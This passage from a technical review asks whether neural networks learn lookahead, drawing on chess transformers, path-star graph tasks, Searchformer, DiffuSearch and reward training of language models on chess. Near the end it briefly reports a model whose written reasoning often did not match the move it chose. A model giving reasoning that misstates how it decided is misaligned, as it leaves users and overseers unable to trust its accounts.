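The same paper compares three targets for training a 9-million-parameter network on a million games: the value of each move, the value of each position, and Stockfish's best move alone. The table gives Elo ratings relative to the best-move network.

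| Target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

A million games contain about 1.6 billion move values but only about 55 million positions, so the move-value network has far more to learn from. When every network got 40 million labels, the two value targets were equally good, and the best-move target still trailed them by about 250 points.

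Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best-move label does worse because it discards all information about the other moves, and that training on the teacher's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap. They didn't test this, but it agrees with the Hex experiment in which visit shares made a better target than the chosen move. The value networks also likely do better because they get more computation during play. They run once per legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, while the best-move network runs once. With position values, the program also makes each move on the board before the network evaluates the result, so one step of lookahead happens outside the network.

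The network did not improve when its teacher, Stockfish, had ten times as long to evaluate each move. It solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 84.0% at the normal setting. At this size, the network was evidently not limited by how far ahead Stockfish had looked.

### What the ratings leave open

These results measure playing strength, and Ruoss and colleagues did not examine the networks' activations. The results are convincing evidence against memorization, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data. But the networks could handle new positions with general heuristics rather than search.

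The effect of depth is at best weak evidence of search. Among networks with the same number of parameters, those with 2, 4 and 8 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5% and 79.5% of puzzles, respectively, and there was little gain beyond 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer might carry out an iterative computation such as search across its layers. But a deeper network can also combine more patterns, and the 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one.

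The networks' failures suggest that any lookahead they have is unreliable. In most of its losses to other programs, the largest transformer lost because of a single tactical blunder. The smallest transformer's rating fell from 2,054 to 1,539 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares but keeps their moves. A general lookahead procedure should also work in this variant, although the network would still have to judge the unfamiliar positions at the end of each line. The transformers represent each square of the board as a separate token, so the patching experiments on Leela could probably be repeated on them.

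### A first step that only lookahead reveals

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced a much simpler task on which transformers fail. In its "path-star" graphs, several paths of equal length lead from one central node. The network gets the central node, a goal at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of the graph's connections, and must write out the path to the goal.

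Suppose the centre is 5 and the goal is 9, and these are the paths:

- 5 → 2 → 8 → 1
- 5 → 7 → 3 → 9
- 5 → 4 → 6 → 0

The answer is 5, 7, 3, 9. It is easy to find by working backwards, because 9 comes from 3, 3 from 7, and 7 from the centre. The hard step for the network is writing the 7, because it has to choose between 2, 7 and 4 before it has written anything that would help.

Language models normally train by "teacher forcing", in which the network predicts each item of the answer after seeing the correct items before it. If the answer is a path through nodes 7, 3 and 9, a network that has seen the 7 can find the 3 by following the connection from 7, and then find the 9 in the same way. It can therefore predict every node except the first without looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's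 reactions.

The only remaining error is then on the first step, where guessing among three nodes gives a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. A network that learns to work back one step, from 9 to 3, does no better, because 3 is not one of the candidates for the first step. The loss stays at 1.10 until the network can also get from 3 to 7. On longer paths, more steps have to be right at once. If the network had ten possible operations for each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first step alone grows exponentially with the number of steps.

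In their experiments, the networks fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly but did no better on new graphs than picking a path at random. This happened with transformers and with Mamba, a recurrent architecture, and pretraining on ordinary text didn't prevent it. To confirm the cheat, the researchers gave the trained networks a random first step. The networks almost always followed that path to its end, even when it led away from the goal, except on some graphs with many paths. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracked the order in which a network learns the nodes. Accuracy on the first step rose on the training graphs because the network was memorizing them, but stayed at chance on new graphs.

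Every graph in a path-star experiment has paths of the same length, so partial lookahead is useless on all of them. The argument about incremental steps would fail here because it depends on having some positions where each extra step of lookahead helps.

### Two changes to the target

When the answer is reversed to 9, 3, 7, 5, even small networks trained from scratch learn the task, because each node is now one connection away from the node before it. But the network no longer needs internal lookahead, since it writes out the backward steps one at a time.

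The other change keeps the original order but hides the correct answer during training, so the network must predict every node from the graph alone. In the example, predicting the 3 now requires working back one step from 9, and a network that learns to do this lowers its loss. Predicting the 7 then takes only one more step. On graphs with five paths, Bachmann and Nagarajan saw the network learn the later nodes before the earlier ones. Including the later nodes in the target means that training rewards intermediate steps, which a label containing only the first step would leave out.

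This "teacherless" training worked only on some of the easier graphs. On most of the others, the networks couldn't fit the training data. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the original failure to optimization, since a transformer can represent the solution and learn it from a modified target. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), it is still unknown whether a standard language model can learn the task under teacher forcing.

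### Learning to search a graph from the first step

Under different conditions, first-step labels can teach a network to search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on 883 million examples to name the next node on the way to a goal, in graphs of up to 41 nodes. They measured each example's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network must follow before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

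The training data made a large difference. In graphs with random connections, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a network trained on these graphs did badly when it needed about five steps. The researchers also built a "balanced" set, in which every depth was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. A network trained on this set was almost perfect on every kind of graph tested. When training was limited to 12 steps, the network could also manage 13 and 14, but no more.

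The researchers traced the network's method by changing individual attention weights and patching activations. For each node, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the next layer records that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, so six layers are enough for fairly long paths. The network follows all the branches in parallel and picks the one that reaches the goal. It learned this internal search from training only on the correct first step.

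Saparov and colleagues also trained a network on star-shaped graphs like Bachmann and Nagarajan's, but varied the number and length of the paths. It performed reasonably well on the balanced set, perhaps because the shorter paths provided the easy cases that the path-star task lacks. But the study also used thousands of times more examples, and its networks could read the list of connections in both directions, so the reason for the different outcome is uncertain.

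Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't help. When the network could write out intermediate steps, as a language model does when it reasons in text, it needed fewer layers but still had difficulty with larger graphs.

Two studies found a similar dependence on the data in a related task, deciding which nodes of a graph are connected. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), two-layer transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs of the kind they had trained on, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains or two dense clusters. Adding layers did not fix this. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalization on separate chains, even when the network trained on chains.

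Ordinary chess games probably resemble the random graphs more than the balanced set, because many positions don't require a long calculation. Training on these games may teach a network short lookahead but do little to extend it, which would fit Cruz's finding that Leela's lookahead fades by the seventh move.

### Training on the search itself

Some researchers have trained networks to predict more of a search than its first move. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on records of searches by A*, the program that Taufeeque and colleagues used to solve Sokoban levels. Each record listed the positions that A* added to its list of candidates and those it finished examining, along with their estimated costs. One group of networks learned to write out this trace and then the plan, while another learned to write only the plan.

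In a further step, the researchers had a trace-trained network solve each training puzzle 32 times, kept the shortest trace that ended in an optimal plan, and trained the network on it. They repeated this three times and called the result Searchformer. It used 26.8% fewer search steps than A* on the puzzles it solved optimally. The results for 200 new Sokoban puzzles were:

| Parameters | Training target | Solved | Solved optimally |
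| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 million | plan only | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| 45 million | trace and plan | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 45 million | shortened traces (Searchformer) | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| 175 million | plan only | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| 175 million | trace and plan | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| 757 million | plan only | 96.5% | 92.2% |

The traces improved the share of optimal solutions by three or four percentage points, but at 175 million parameters they didn't increase the share of puzzles solved. They helped more in mazes, especially with 100,000 training examples or fewer, where the plan-only networks got much worse. The plan-only networks were also trained on the whole plan, which is a stronger target than the first move alone.

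Searchformer is poor evidence about internal lookahead because it writes out its search, in traces that can run to thousands of items. At each point it only has to work out the next entry, as in the reversed path-star task. The plan-only networks may be more informative because they have to choose the first step without a trace. They still solve more than 90% of the puzzles, so teacher forcing doesn't always prevent a network from learning to plan.

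### Training on future positions

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested chess training targets that include future moves and positions. Each target contained Stockfish's best move, the resulting position, the best reply, and so on, for four moves in total. The network, DiffuSearch, learned to fill in randomly hidden parts of this sequence. When it plays, the whole sequence starts out hidden, and the network fills it in over 20 passes, revising its less confident guesses. The first move can therefore change in response to the positions predicted after it.

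After training on 10,000 games, DiffuSearch chose Stockfish's move in 41.3% of test positions, compared with 22.1% for a network of the same design that learned only the best move. DiffuSearch's rating was 653 Elo points higher than that network's. It was also rated 542 points above a player that added 100 simulations of tree search to networks trained on the same games.

Most of the gain came from learning what moves do to the board. Ye and colleagues changed the part of the target that follows the best move and measured how often the network still found Stockfish's move:

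| Target after the best move | Stockfish's move chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 22.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |
| Stockfish's moves without positions | 15.1% |

Random continuations accounted for about 17 of the 19 percentage points gained. Stockfish's own line of play, the part that comes from search, added only two. The later moves in that line made results worse when the target left out the positions.

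The training method also mattered. An ordinary language-model transformer trained on the same sequences reached only 27.4%. It writes the best move first, so the later positions can't influence the choice, much as in the path-star task. A network that had to predict the whole sequence at once did worse, at 20.6%. Predicting the sequence this way resembles the teacherless training that worked on some path-star graphs, and its failure here suggests that adding the future to the target is not enough by itself.

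DiffuSearch's advantage over first-move training shrank from 19 to 12 percentage points when the number of games rose to 100,000, the most Ye and colleagues used. Ruoss and colleagues' best-move network, trained on a million games, reached 56.7%, compared with 48.7% for DiffuSearch trained on 100,000. Training on future positions may therefore mainly reduce the amount of data a network needs.

DiffuSearch represents later moves, since it outputs them, but only about half of its predicted fourth moves are legal. The comparisons show that training on future play improves the first move. To show that a particular choice depends on the predicted line, researchers would need to intervene, for example by changing a predicted position partway through and checking whether the first move changes.

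### Dense and sparse rewards for language models

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a search-trained network as a source of reward. They trained three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. For each position, the model wrote several answers, each with reasoning and a move, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

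The sparse reward is 1 if the answer's move is the correct one and 0 otherwise. The dense reward is the chance of winning after the move, as predicted by Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer. The difference matters most when the model rarely finds the correct move. If the model finds it 2% of the time and writes eight answers, there is an 85% chance that all eight are wrong. When that happens, the model learns nothing from the sparse reward, but the dense reward can still give the better wrong moves higher scores.

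Sparse rewards failed completely for two of the three models. Dense rewards generally did better, and they also beat direct training on the correct moves, but puzzle accuracy levelled off at about 25–30%. The transformer that supplied the dense reward solves 95.4% of Lichess puzzles, so the models learned only a small part of its ability.

The dense reward comes from a network that learned Stockfish's evaluations, so it gives the model search results in the form of a reward. This comparison therefore doesn't show that reward works better than search targets. Unlike a visit distribution, though, the dense reward grades only the moves the model tries.

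Hwang and colleagues suspected that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess. When they gave the original models a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position, every model scored 0%. When the models had to choose the better of two moves, none scored above 54%. Training first on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model made the written analysis more thorough but didn't raise the plateau. A model can't look ahead if it can't tell where the pieces will stand after a move, which fits DiffuSearch's large gain from correct positions.

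The plateau may depend on what the model learns before reward training. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model first on chess data and then on reward, and report that it surpassed the leading open-source reasoning models at chess. Training first on best moves gave the strongest play, but after reward training the model's written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Training first on sequences of several moves gave comparable play, with reasoning that matched the moves and more stable reward training.
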